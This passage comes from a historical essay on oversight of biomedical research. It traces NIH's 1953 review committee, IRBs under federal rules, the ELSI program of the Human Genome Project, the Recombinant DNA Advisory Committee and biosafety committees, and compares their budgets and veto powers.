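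The patient had the clearest veto. If the physician or an advisory group thought a procedure was unusually hazardous, it could not begin until the patient had signed a statement that he understood the procedure and its dangers and was willing to take part. This was a serious protection for 1953, but it depended on what the physician told him.

The text of the NIH policy exempted ordinary projects from central review and gave the committees power only to recommend. Later accounts sometimes make the policy sound stronger than it was. For example, Homedes and Ugalde (2025), in *¿Esperamos demasiado de los comités de ética en investigación existentes?*, write that NIH began in 1953 to require a review panel's approval for all clinical research projects in its own facilities.

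A stronger rule was conceivable at the time. According to the National Academies, Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson issued a policy the same year that required approval from the secretary of the military service concerned for human research related to atomic, biological and chemical warfare. That gave a veto to a senior official, though not to an independent committee.

### What the committee did in practice

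Every project with healthy volunteers went to the Clinical Research Committee, but a project with patients went only if somebody referred it, according to Frankel's *The Public Health Service Guidelines Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (1972). The director of NIH had the final say. James Shannon, who held that post from 1955 to 1968, told Frankel that officials had thought it intrusive for an administrative body to interfere between doctor and patient.

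This gap became visible within a few years, when Shannon read research plans from the institutes and found that investigators too often called a procedure safe because somebody had already used it on a patient with a particular disease. Such procedures received less careful review than they would have if the subject had been healthy. The 1953 policy had warned against much the same reasoning, but investigators still relied on it.

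Review did not guarantee protection for healthy subjects either. *Behind Closed Doors* (Stark, 2011) combines an archival history of the committee with observations of three modern IRBs. Some of the documents Stark found concern virus studies on more than 1,000 federal prisoners whom NIH brought to its facilities, according to Wesleyan University's *Stark Finds Treasure Buried Within the Bureaucracies*. Researchers deliberately infected prisoners with influenza and other viruses. Stark concluded that the review boards helped keep such experiments out of public view, and that their structure allowed them to override objections from participating scientists and physicians.

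So a review committee can add to the researchers' authority instead of limiting it. A doctor with doubts about an experiment may find it harder to refuse once respected colleagues have recommended it. NIH's history credits the end of prisoner testing at the hospital to its director, Jack Masur, and his interest in limiting the hazards to healthy subjects. Unlike the committee, Masur had authority over the building.

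### From one hospital to the whole country

Other institutions were slow to copy the Clinical Center. In 1962, nine years after NIH adopted its policy, researchers at Boston University wrote to 86 departments of medicine and received 52 replies. Frankel reports that nine departments, about one in six of those that replied, had a document on procedures for clinical research, and that only two of these documents applied generally to all such research. Sixteen departments used special consent forms. The share of all 86 departments with a document would be even lower if those without rules were less likely to reply.

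By then NIH was funding a rapidly growing amount of research elsewhere, and Shannon had begun to worry about it. A surgeon at one university hospital transplanted an animal's kidney into a patient without consulting anyone at the medical school. In 1963, two doctors at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn had patients injected with cancer cells without telling them what the injections contained. The Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, had helped fund the project.

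Shannon had asked a group of officials and advisers to study the problem. They reported in November 1964 that any code or standards from NIH would probably "inhibit, delay, or distort" research. Shannon rejected this part of the report as "wholly unsatisfactory", because it implied that what scientists did within their own institutions was no concern of the agency that paid them.

On February 8, 1966, the surgeon general ordered the Public Health Service to stop funding clinical research on people without prior review. Each application had to show how a committee of colleagues at the investigator's institution would review his judgment about the subjects' rights, the methods of obtaining consent, and the risks and benefits. The order covered renewals and continuations as well as new grants, so it reached studies already under way.

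The committees still had limited power. In July 1966 the Public Health Service let each institution file a single general assurance instead of one for every application. The institution had to explain how it would ensure that its researchers followed the committee's "advice". In March 1967 the service stopped requiring institutions to certify that they had reviewed each application, because some found this bothersome. It restored the requirement in 1969 because officials wanted to be sure that institutions had noticed which proposals involved human subjects.

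A much larger scandal followed in 1972, when the public learned that the Public Health Service had for 40 years observed Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without giving them effective treatment. The government asked the Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel whether existing government protections for research subjects were adequate, and the panel answered in its *Report on Charge III*. Public anger over Tuskegee and other abuses led Congress to act, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare issued binding regulations on May 30, 1974, and Congress passed the National Research Act that July.

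Under the 1953 policy, a study of patients went ahead without committee review unless somebody recognized that it was unusual and referred it. Under the 1974 regulations, no department-funded activity with human subjects could begin until an IRB had reviewed and approved it. This is the opposite of what happens in Aghion and Tirole's model, where an uninformed superior lets the subordinate's project through.

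Most institutions already had a committee in 1974. A national commission that Congress set up under the act found that boards had existed for many years at most of the 500 institutions where they operated (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 1978). The funder's 1966 conditions probably explain much of this spread, since few departments had written procedures in 1962. The law then made the committees' advice binding.

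### How the federal veto works

According to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001), the department revised its regulations in 1981, after the commission set out its ethical principles in the Belmont Report. The current version is still at 45 CFR 46 in the Code of Federal Regulations. Many other federal agencies adopted the core of the regulations in 1991 as the Common Rule.

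An IRB can approve a study, require changes or reject it. University or hospital officials can reject a study the IRB has approved, perhaps because it costs too much, but they cannot approve one the IRB has rejected. The IRB can also suspend or end its approval if researchers do not follow its requirements or subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

The commission defended this arrangement in 1978, arguing that investigators always face a potential conflict between pursuing knowledge and protecting their subjects, so people independent of the research should share the decision. It wanted the IRB to have the "final word" on ethics at its institution. Half of the boards at the time allowed investigators to appeal. The commission suggested that any appeals body should look only into prejudice or unfairness and should not be able to reverse the decision.

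The IRB's independence is limited, though, because the institution creates it and chooses its members, only one of whom has to come from outside. The commission recommended fixed terms of at least a year and removal only for good cause, which would protect a member who angers a powerful professor.

The veto also covers only certain dangers. Under the federal rules, an IRB should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks. For example, an IRB could stop a virus study that endangers its volunteers, but it isn't responsible for deciding whether the results might help somebody make a weapon. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review later tried to fill this gap for research at that university.

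### Busy boards and unreadable forms

Before making its recommendations, the commission looked for evidence on how the boards performed. It judged the existing studies, including Bernard Barber and colleagues' 1973 book *Research on Human Subjects*, to be dated, limited in depth or based on single boards, so it paid the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center for a new one. The center's researchers sampled 61 institutions and studied the research that those institutions' boards had reviewed between July 1974 and June 1975. They interviewed about 3,900 people, including more than 2,000 investigators and over 800 board members or others who knew the boards well.

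Investigators reported that more than half of all proposals changed in some way during review, although this figure includes requests for more information. Boards required changes to informed consent in a quarter of proposals. They required changes to the scientific design, the choice of subjects, the risks or the protection of confidentiality in only 3 to 4 percent each. An average board reviewed 43 proposals a year, so at these rates it would have changed consent arrangements in about 11 and the risks in one or two.

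The commission's summary does not give a rate of rejection, and a low one would be as ambiguous as an unused veto.

The researchers compared consent forms before and after review and found no significant difference in completeness or readability, even where the board had demanded changes. Only 18 percent of the forms covered all or nearly all of six basic points, such as the purpose of the research and its risks. No more than 15 percent used language as simple as that of *Time* magazine. Boards hardly ever changed who asked for consent, or when and where.

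This is good evidence for the objection that legal power can produce paperwork instead of protection. A form is easy to check and leaves a record that the committee did something. It matters more whether a frightened patient understands that he may refuse, but a committee cannot find that out from a file.

One result suggests that the boards had more influence than the before-and-after comparison shows. The boards that most often demanded changes to consent forms also received more complete forms. The commission thought this was probably an indirect effect of the boards' attention to consent forms. Investigators may have learned what their board wanted and improved their forms before submitting them. But institutions with careful researchers may also have had demanding boards.

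The survey also makes it difficult to call any board strong or weak overall. It measured, among other things, how thoroughly boards discussed proposals, whether they monitored research, and how their members and investigators rated them. A board that did well on one measure was usually no more likely to do well on another, and a board's membership made almost no difference to any of the measures. Investigators gave lower ratings to boards that often asked for more information, which gave boards that wanted good ratings a reason to ask less often.

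Nearly all investigators and committee members said that review protected subjects at least to some extent. But a quarter of the biomedical researchers and 38 percent of the behavioral and social scientists considered it at least partly an unwarranted intrusion on their autonomy.

### Who paid for the work

The boards relied mainly on their members' time. The average IRB had 14 members, who each spent about 54 hours a year on it. Their combined 760 hours came to less than half of one full-time job, although the busiest board in the survey used 5,000 hours. Fewer than 5 percent of members had received special training for the role.

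Institutions recovered the cost of review through overhead payments on their federal grants, so IRBs had to compete for money with everything else overhead supports, such as libraries and heating. The commission wanted Congress to fund at least part of the boards' costs directly, for example some of the chair's salary or administrative help. This earmarked money would have been modest, and the commission said it should not come out of the research budget.

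The law gave IRBs an absolute veto but no protected budget. A university that could not overrule its board could still leave it with one part-time secretary and 300 proposals. An overworked board might delay everything, and researchers would complain. Or it might approve studies after a brief look, which causes less trouble until a study goes wrong.

### Johns Hopkins and the power to cut off funds

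In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling the drug hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The university's IRB had approved the study. In July the federal Office for Human Research Protections suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins, one of the largest medical research institutions in the country.

The office criticized the IRB as well as the investigators. It found that the board had not gotten enough information about the safety of inhaling the drug, and that it had approved most new studies without discussing each one at a full meeting. The university submitted a plan to correct these failings, and within days the government began to let research resume, although many studies first needed a new review.

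The board had always had the veto, but it lacked the information, and probably the time, to see that it should use it. Its authority was therefore formal rather than real. The government held the sanction that frightened the whole university, because federal agencies paid for the research and could withdraw the permission that the money depended on.

A sanction of this kind can strengthen an IRB from outside. A dean who remembers July 2001 has a reason to give the board more staff, and a cardiologist has a reason to care whether a colleague's asthma study received a proper review. But the effect depends on whether people believe the government might act. Between May 1974 and the commission's report in 1978, the department terminated no grants or contracts for violating its rules on human subjects.

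### Oversight since 2001

The government rarely inspects most boards. The United States has about 2,300 institutional review boards (IRBs), according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) from GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. One of the agencies that oversees them aims for only three or four routine inspections a year. Even at four a year, it would take about 575 years to visit every board once. The Food and Drug Administration also inspects boards, and both agencies can investigate complaints, but neither had examined how many inspections would be enough.

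The University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* quotes GAO as concluding that the two overseers had also not assessed how effective IRBs are. Nearly half a century after the Michigan survey, the government could count the boards but did not know how well they protected people. In response, a federal advisory committee approved its own recommendations that October (SACHRP, 2023).

Review has moved away from the institutions where research takes place. In 1978 the commission preferred local boards because their members knew local conditions. A trial at 40 hospitals could then need 40 reviews, each with its own requested changes. Since 2018, NIH has generally required a single IRB for studies it funds at several US sites, and since 2020 the Common Rule has required one for most federally funded cooperative research. A hospital can still decline to take part, but its own board no longer decides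 for the study as a whole.

Some of the central boards are commercial companies that charge for reviews. GAO found that university boards reviewed most research on certain investigational drugs between 2012 and 2020. Commercial boards had still attracted political attention by then, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and two colleagues had asked for GAO's investigation. The Office of Senator Warren (2023) gave the critics' reading of the report, which was that private equity firms' takeover of IRBs had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight.

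A commercial IRB has the same formal veto as a university's, and it may have more staff and more experience with a particular kind of trial. But it also has customers, and a drug company that dislikes its decisions can take its next trial to a competing IRB. A university board faces pressure from colleagues instead, and it isn't clear which pressure makes it harder to refuse a study.

### Was the early committee stronger?

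The earlier scoring sheet allows a rough comparison of the Clinical Research Committee under the 1953 policy with a typical university IRB under the federal rules. Blanks mark items with too little evidence to score.

| Item | Clinical Research Committee | IRB under federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Appointment and removal | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Budget | – | 0 |
| 3. Veto | 0 | 2 |
| 4. Involvement | 1 | 1 |
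| 5. Information | 0 | 2 |
| 6. Effect | – | 1 |

The IRB receives two points for information because it may send someone to observe a study, although only slightly more than a third of the boards in the Michigan survey had ever done so. It receives one point for effect because many changes to proposals have been documented. Individual boards surely deserved higher or lower scores.

On this evidence, the early committee was weaker than later ones. This doesn't show that being early made it weak, because the later boards had an external mandate, which the first committee lacked. Shannon and his colleagues also had to learn from the failures of the 1950s and 1960s what a committee needed to be able to do.

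Institutions founded since 1974 offer a better comparison. A hospital that opened in 1985 needed an IRB's approval before its first federally funded study on people, while an old university may have created its board after a century of medical research. Federal law gives both boards the same veto, so how early an institution created its board no longer affects the board's legal authority. The boards may still differ in how much authority they have in practice. The commission's account of the Michigan survey compares boards by membership, procedures and workload, but not by age.

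The 1953 committee may have mattered more as a model for later ones. The commission credited the policy with introducing the idea that a group should consider a project's risks and what its subjects need to know. Shannon, who had helped plan the Clinical Center's organization in 1949, led NIH when the Public Health Service extended committee review to outside institutions. When the scandals of the 1960s made some rule unavoidable, officials had a working example of review by colleagues and did not need to invent a federal inspectorate.

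But NIH also had another model. Since 1946 it had sent grant applications to panels of outside scientists, who judged their quality, and the commission described the 1966 requirement as a supplement to that system. Officials might have chosen committees of colleagues even if the Clinical Center had never had one. The Clinical Center's model also had little effect by itself, as the Boston University survey showed, and it spread when grants came to depend on it.

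The Clinical Center's early design also lasted, though in a less helpful way. Thomas Chalmers, who became the hospital's director in 1970, tried to centralize oversight of clinical research there. The Medical Board instead let oversight pass to the institutes, which had held most of the authority since the 1949 meetings. According to NIH's history, the board followed the standards Congress was imposing on researchers elsewhere rather than developing its own.

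## What happened to oversight built into biology projects from the start?

NIH gave the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) program of the Human Genome Project a guaranteed share of the project's money. It gave the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), created in 1974 when scientists had just learned to splice genes, a say in which experiments could go ahead. The Clinical Center's first ethics committee had neither. Both ELSI and the RAC began early, and neither got what the other had, so comparing them helps show whether guaranteed money or power over projects lasts longer.

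### A promise at a press conference

The Human Genome Project set out to read all three billion letters of human DNA. NIH and the US Department of Energy (DOE) ran the American part, which they expected to take 15 years and cost about $3 billion. Money for it first appeared in the federal budget for fiscal year 1988, which began in October 1987 (Hanna 1995, in *Society's Choices*).

In October 1988 James Watson took charge of NIH's new genome office. Answering a reporter's question at a press conference, he announced that part of the budget would pay for studies of the project's effects on society. *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (Juengst, 1996) puts the promised share at 3 to 5 percent. Eric Juengst, who ran the ELSI branch at NIH from 1990 to 1994, writes that experts had already warned Congress about genetic discrimination, but nobody had suggested that the project itself should pay for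 such studies. The announcement surprised both the scientists and the congressional subcommittee that funded NIH.

NIH's genome advisers set up a working group on ethics in January 1989. It held its first formal meeting that September, a month before the government created the center it would advise, the National Center for Human Genome Research (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*). The project's official 15-year schedule began in October 1990. The working group started slightly after the first genome funding but long before large-scale sequencing, which was only at the pilot stage in early 1996.

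People still disagree about why Watson created the program. He said at the time that the public was afraid of genetic knowledge and that the problems deserved "real money". Colleagues who helped him create the program told Hanna that he meant it. But Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the working group, reported that he said at a policy meeting that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". He may have been joking, but the remark fairly describes the program's design, which gave it plenty of money and no power over the research.

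Some of Watson's colleagues at NIH thought even that was too much. At a briefing in 1990, a senior official asked why he wanted to subsidize "self-styled 'ethicists'". Watson replied that the ethical concerns were already public, and the official asked why he wanted to give them more publicity.

DOE had not planned an ethics program. At a hearing in 1989, Al Gore, then a senator, questioned a DOE official about this and said that setting money aside would signal whether the department deserved to be taken seriously. Watson warned DOE that Congress would "chop your head off" if it did not pay for ethics. The department then committed 3 percent of its genome research funds. Unlike the project's other set-aside, which a founder chose to create, DOE's began under pressure from a legislator.

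### The money lasted

NIH's set-aside for ELSI started at 3 percent, or $1.5 million, in fiscal year 1990, rose to 4.7 percent the next year and averaged 5.1 percent from 1992 to 1995, according to NHGRI's *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program*. (The genome center became NHGRI, the National Human Genome Research Institute, in 1997.) In June 1993 Congress wrote the set-aside into law, requiring the center to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on the ethical and legal issues of the genome project.

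The set-aside continued after the Human Genome Project ended in 2003. DOE, which was not legally required to set aside money, eventually closed its own ELSI program. In 2020 NHGRI spent about $22 million on ELSI, or 5.12 percent of its $430 million budget for outside research. From 2018 to 2021 the share stayed between 5.1 and 5.4 percent.

The law may therefore have turned a minimum share into something close to a maximum. In 1991 Watson suggested that the share could reach 10 percent by 1996. The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly chaired the working group that year, asked why it should not be 50 percent, since tests for genetic diseases were arriving much faster than treatments. Neither figure was realistic once the law set the standard at 5 percent. Wildavsky found that budget officials tend to argue about changes to last year's amount, and a fixed percentage leaves little room for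 that.

The money also came with some independence. Outside researchers proposed their own projects, and peer reviewers judged them, as with other NIH grants. NIH canceled one conference grant that reviewers had approved, then reinstated it after a national controversy. A geneticist at one review meeting said the program was the only one in federal science he knew "that feeds the dogs that bite it". Juengst lists several grantees who used the program's money to criticize the genome project's priorities or assumptions.

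However, the program assumed that genome research was worth doing, so it would not pay for a study of whether the government should spend the $3 billion on something else. Juengst, who defended the program, accepted this limit. Dolan and colleagues, who work in ELSI research, add that studies critical of genome science may have had less chance of funding because NHGRI wanted results it could use in medicine.

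Other governments copied the idea, but mainly its budget, which is easier to copy than a power to stop work. In 2001 the Netherlands reserved 4 percent of a €189 million genomics budget for social and ethical research, and some Norwegian programs set aside 2 to 5 percent. *From reading to writing genomes* calls ELSI a template for funders who want to build ethics into research.

### An adviser with no authority

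The working group was separate from the grants program. It began with seven members. Its chair, Nancy Wexler, was a psychologist who studied Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. The genome center's director could dismiss the other six at any time. Under federal rules on advisory committees, the group did not exist between meetings. The agencies paid for its activities from their administrative budgets, not from the protected 5 percent.

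NIH nevertheless gave ELSI the task of developing policy on matters such as the confidentiality of test results and the quality of genetic tests. Hanna thought these would be "awesome goals for an entire government", and that the design's basic flaw was that the program had "no authority to affect policy". The program also had no clear way to pass on what it learned. At a 1991 hearing, a congressman asked how a useful recommendation from an ELSI study would reach Congress. NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, replied that the department would review it and might send it to the White House, but that Congress could also read the study for itself. In 1992 a House committee concluded that there was no process for turning ELSI research into recommendations.

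Hanna's main example was cystic fibrosis, a serious inherited disease of the lungs and digestion. Scientists identified the gene in 1989, which made it possible to test healthy people for a faulty copy. The working group worried that doctors would offer the test widely before anybody knew how to explain the results. It held a workshop in September 1990 and urged the genome center to support pilot studies. The center asked for proposals in April 1991, and eight institutions shared $1 million to start work in 1992.

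Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had already published its own report on carrier testing in August 1992, and by early 1993 the test had become much cheaper and could detect 90 to 95 percent of carriers. Hanna expected the pilot studies to help counselors but to contribute little to policy.

The studies turned out to be more useful than she expected. They found much less public interest in the test than experts had predicted, and showed that videos and brochures could explain it adequately. Most people who took the test did not become unduly anxious. Boyer and McEwen, in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, report that the results were the basis for a 1997 NIH conference, and that two medical societies used its recommendations in their guidelines for doctors. The studies had some influence even before they produced results, because the American Society of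 Human Genetics advised caution about testing until the studies were complete.

Hanna was right that the process was slow, since six years passed between the call for proposals and the conference. NHGRI said the work started late partly because the ELSI program did not yet exist when scientists found the gene. For inherited cancers, the program called for studies in 1994, before anyone had identified a breast cancer gene. This comparison is the closest thing to a test of timing in the program's history, and it favors an early start, although the evidence comes from the program's own review.

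Work on employment discrimination followed a similar course. In 1991 the working group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, to protect people whose genes put them at risk of disease. The commission adopted none of the group's recommendations. ELSI researchers, a Senate committee and the Justice Department continued to argue with the commission, and in March 1995 it issued guidance that extended the protection. Hanna had cited the refusal but also praised the attempt as the kind of direct contact between agencies that ELSI should make routine.

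Juengst took such cases as proof that ELSI did not need formal authority. He called it an "un-commission", a community of experts who could take their findings to whichever regulator, medical society or legislator could act. This reasonably describes how the program influenced the use of genetic tests. But in each case someone else made the decision, and it concerned doctors or employers, not the genome project's laboratories. Hanna was right about the group's authority, though she underestimated what it could achieve by persuasion.

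### The dispute of 1996

Francis Collins, a physician and geneticist who succeeded Watson in 1993, wanted the working group to concentrate on policy. He gave it two professional staff positions, paid for from the budget of his own new laboratories instead of from ELSI grants. He also brought in clinicians, lay members and genome scientists. Juengst thought this was a mistake, because it would make the group look like a commission without giving it a commission's powers.

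Early in 1996 Collins vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics, the study of how genes influence behavior. Andrews, who had become chair the year before, resigned in February. She accused the genome center of interfering with the group's budget and position statements. She also said Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without asking the others. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy needed limits because it was "not a free-standing commission".

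Formally, Collins was right. The group had no charter of its own, no control over its membership and no reserved money, so its independence depended on the restraint of the director, who held the only veto in the dispute.

In April 1996 Collins and Aristides Patrinos, who led DOE's part of the project, appointed a committee to review the working group. In its report, which NHGRI published, the committee noted serious concerns about the group's lack of resources and independence, and about whether the center's staff had shared enough information with the group. But the committee thought that no single group inside a genome agency could make policy on insurance, employment and medical care. It recommended dividing the work. A smaller committee would evaluate the research grants, NIH would coordinate ethics across its institutes, and a separate committee would advise the secretary of health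 and human services on genetics policy.

The remaining members of the working group resigned, expecting the change, and the group's role ended by 1997. Boyer and McEwen, who both directed the ELSI program, describe the review as part of routine five-year planning. Dolan and colleagues consider whether Collins and Patrinos used it to get rid of a group whose agenda did not match NIH's, but leave the question open. The timing suggests that the resignation was probably connected to the review. However, a committee that only wanted to silence critics probably would not have proposed a new committee at a higher level of government. The department did create an advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998.

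The working group's successors at the genome center had the narrower task of analyzing the ELSI grants, suggesting priorities and advising the center's council. The 1993 law did not mention the working group, but it did protect a percentage of the budget, and that protection survived.

### Seventy-five percent of one man

In the spring of 1996, while the working group was breaking up, genome project members learned that researchers had prepared several collections of human DNA for sequencing without proper consent or review by an IRB. One apparently came from the body of a 19-year-old whose family had donated it to science but had not agreed to this use. Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024) reconstructs these events from more than 100 internal documents.

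Collins and Patrinos issued new rules requiring that donors be anonymous, even to the scientists, and that the published genome combine DNA from several people, which would make any one of them harder to identify. Boyer and McEwen describe this guidance as the first time the ELSI program's expertise contributed directly to the genome researchers' daily work. The following year, 20 volunteers in Buffalo, New York, gave blood. According to their consent form, researchers expected to take no more than 10 percent of the final sequence from any one of them.

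In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched a private company to sequence the genome before the public project could. The public project's leaders wanted to go faster, and the best material they had was the DNA of a single donor from Buffalo, known as RP11. They planned to take 60 to 90 percent of the sequence from one donor. In September Collins wrote to colleagues that the form said only "expect", and asked "how far can we push this?"

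The Buffalo hospital's IRB voted unanimously against trying to find the ten male donors and ask them again. It argued that the 10 percent figure was not a guarantee, that a search could endanger RP11's anonymity, and that delaying the genome would itself be unethical. Nearly 75 percent of the draft sequence published in 2001 came from RP11. Patrinos later told Undark that the project's leaders had been "panicking" about the deadline.

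By September 1998 the ELSI working group had been gone for more than a year. Even if it had survived, it could only have objected. The IRB had authority over the consent process and used that authority to let the work continue. The IRB may have been right that a search would do more harm than good, but at the genome center, nobody whose main task was ethics had the power to insist on the original plan. By the end of fiscal year 1999, NHGRI had spent more than $58 million on ELSI.

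### Gene splicing and the moratorium

The scientists who planned the genome project already knew an earlier example of oversight. In 1973, researchers at a scientific conference heard about new ways to join DNA from different species, producing what is known as recombinant DNA. Two of the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences that such molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* recounts that the academy then asked Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, to lead a study group, whose members included James Watson.

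In July 1974 Berg's group published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiments. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from viruses that infect animals, some of which cause cancer. The group also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and NIH created the RAC that October.

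In February 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers and journalists met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. The RAC held its first meeting the day after the conference ended, and NIH issued guidelines in June 1976. These banned a few kinds of experiments, including the deliberate release of altered organisms. Other experiments required safer laboratories, such as rooms with sealed cabinets and filtered air, or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab.

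The committee was created slightly after the work began, since scientists had made the first recombinant molecules in 1972. But no accident had happened yet, and almost the whole field of genetic engineering still lay ahead. Researchers themselves had asked for the committee. Later scientific leaders considered the episode a success, and Juengst thinks this experience helped some of the genome project's founders accept ELSI.

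### How a grant condition became a rule

NIH had no legal power to regulate laboratories, so it made the guidelines a condition of its grants. Eventually, an institution that accepted NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow the guidelines in all its work of that kind, including projects funded by others. If the institution broke them, NIH could suspend or end its funding, or require it to get NIH's approval before each experiment.

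Researchers took this oversight seriously. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the gene for rat insulin with a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost several federal grants and his position as head of his division.

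The RAC debated the guidelines and the most unusual experiments in public, then advised NIH's director, who made the decision. He could overrule the RAC, but he seldom had a good reason to reject the advice of experts who had discussed a proposal in front of reporters. The RAC was in a better position than the ELSI working group because it advised on a decision that NIH had to make before the work could start.

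### The committee down the hall

NIH could not examine every experiment in the country, so it left most of the work to local committees, now called institutional biosafety committees. Each institution appoints its own. The guidelines require at least five members, two of whom must have no other connection with the institution and represent the surrounding community. The procedure today is roughly as follows:

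1. The researcher describes the organism, the DNA to be inserted and the planned precautions.
2. The committee checks the risk assessment, the laboratory and the training of the staff.
3. For riskier work, the researcher has to wait for the committee's approval. For less risky work, he or she may begin as soon as the committee receives notice. Many routine experiments are exempt.
4. A few experiments also need approval from NIH, for example if they would make a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors use against it.
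5. The institution reports serious accidents and violations to NIH.

The third step determines how much power the committee has. An overworked committee delays experiments that need its approval, but experiments that require only notice go ahead before the committee has considered them. From 1978 on, as evidence accumulated that most gene splicing was safer than its inventors had feared, NIH required only notice for more and more experiments or exempted them altogether, so the committees kept their veto but had fewer occasions to use it.

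Biosafety committees cover some dangers that IRBs leave out, because they must consider risks to neighbors and the environment. But they also depend on the institution for members, staff and money. NIH did not reserve a share of research budgets for them, and a committee at a small college may consist of a few professors who review each other's work.

### Firms outside the rules

The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. Genentech, which became the first well-known biotechnology firm, opened in 1976, the year NIH published the guidelines. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have extended the rules to everyone, but passed none.

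Many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and NIH set up a procedure for them to submit their plans. They had good reasons to comply, such as reassuring neighbors and investors or preparing for a lawsuit. But NIH had no grants to withhold from these companies, so a firm that found a rule too expensive could stop following it.

Some cities filled part of the gap. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), passed an ordinance that made the guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA work in the city. Many biotechnology companies later settled there, so the rule did not drive the industry away. It may even have helped, because a company with a city permit could tell worried residents exactly what it had agreed to.

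The RAC's reach thus depended on who paid for the research. In 1976 this mattered little, since universities with federal grants did most of the research. As private funding grew, the unchanged rule covered a smaller share of the field.

### From approval to advice

During the 1980s the RAC turned from laboratory safety to two new questions. The first was whether scientists should be allowed to release genetically altered organisms outdoors. In 1983 the committee approved a field test of bacteria meant to protect plants from frost. A federal judge stopped the test the next year because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. In 1986 the government gave responsibility for genetically engineered products mainly to the agencies that already regulated pesticides, crops and drugs, whose rules also covered private companies.

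The second question concerned gene therapy, the attempt to treat patients by changing the DNA in their cells. A presidential commission suggested that the RAC review it, and the committee agreed in April 1983, seven years before the first approved trial. Hanna reports that by 1986 the committee had adopted a list of points that researchers had to address in their proposals. In her view, the presidential commission and the committee's gene therapy subcommittee had adequately addressed concerns about this research.

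Gene therapy trials also needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and researchers complained about having to satisfy two federal bodies. In 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the RAC. After protests he kept it, but in 1997 it lost its role in approving trials. It could still discuss unusual proposals in public and make recommendations.

Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a liver disorder, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Investigators then discovered that, of 691 serious adverse events in trials that used the same type of virus, researchers had reported only 39 to NIH promptly, as the guidelines required. Most of the information that the RAC's remaining power depended on had not reached it.

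In 2016 NIH limited the committee's review to exceptional trials, and in 2019 it ended those reviews too. It renamed the committee and asked it to advise on emerging technologies instead. NIH argued that gene therapy had become an ordinary branch of medicine and that the FDA, IRBs and biosafety committees provided enough protection.

The FDA can stop a trial no matter who funds it, so patients in company trials had more legal protection than grant conditions could have given them. But the FDA examines most applications in confidence, so when the RAC stopped its reviews, the public lost meetings that anyone could attend to hear experts disagree.

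| Body | Budget | Authority | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSI grants program | At least 5 percent by law | Selects studies by outside researchers | None |
| ELSI working group | Administrative funds of NIH and DOE | Advice; director could replace most members | None |
| RAC before 1997 | Support from NIH, no reserved share | Public advice on rules and experiments | NIH's director decided on its advice |
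| Local biosafety committees | Whatever the institution provides | Review of covered experiments | Yes, where prior approval is required |

None of the four had both protected money and a veto, both of which Woods's ideal safety organization would have needed. NHGRI could give ELSI 5 percent of its research budget without risking the research funded by the other 95 percent, because ELSI had no power to stop it. Biosafety committees could stop an experiment, but they had to request staff from the institution that wanted to run it.

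### Social scientists inside the laboratory

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), which the US National Science Foundation funded from 2006, tried to bring ethics closer to the work. Synthetic biologists design new biological parts and systems, such as yeast that produces a medicine. Jay Keasling of the University of California, Berkeley, directed the center, which included several universities. Three of its four research areas were technical. The anthropologist Paul Rabinow and the MIT political scientist Kenneth Oye initially led the fourth, called Human Practices.

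Rabinow thought ELSI studied the consequences of research after scientists had already chosen their direction. He wanted social scientists and biologists to choose problems together instead. Relative to the research, this was as early as an ethics group could start. The group had a place in the center's structure and a share of its grant, but the center's leaders could change that share, and the group had no power to refuse a project.

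The collaboration went badly. In *Designing Human Practices* (2012), Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett wrote that the biologists showed little interest in changing their habits. By then Rabinow no longer led the group. Some people at the center had expected more practical help with safety, security and public communication, and Oye's part of the work, on risks and regulation, fitted those expectations better. Personalities and academic styles partly explain what happened, but the biologists could also ignore the parts of Human Practices they did not find useful because their experiments did not depend on it.

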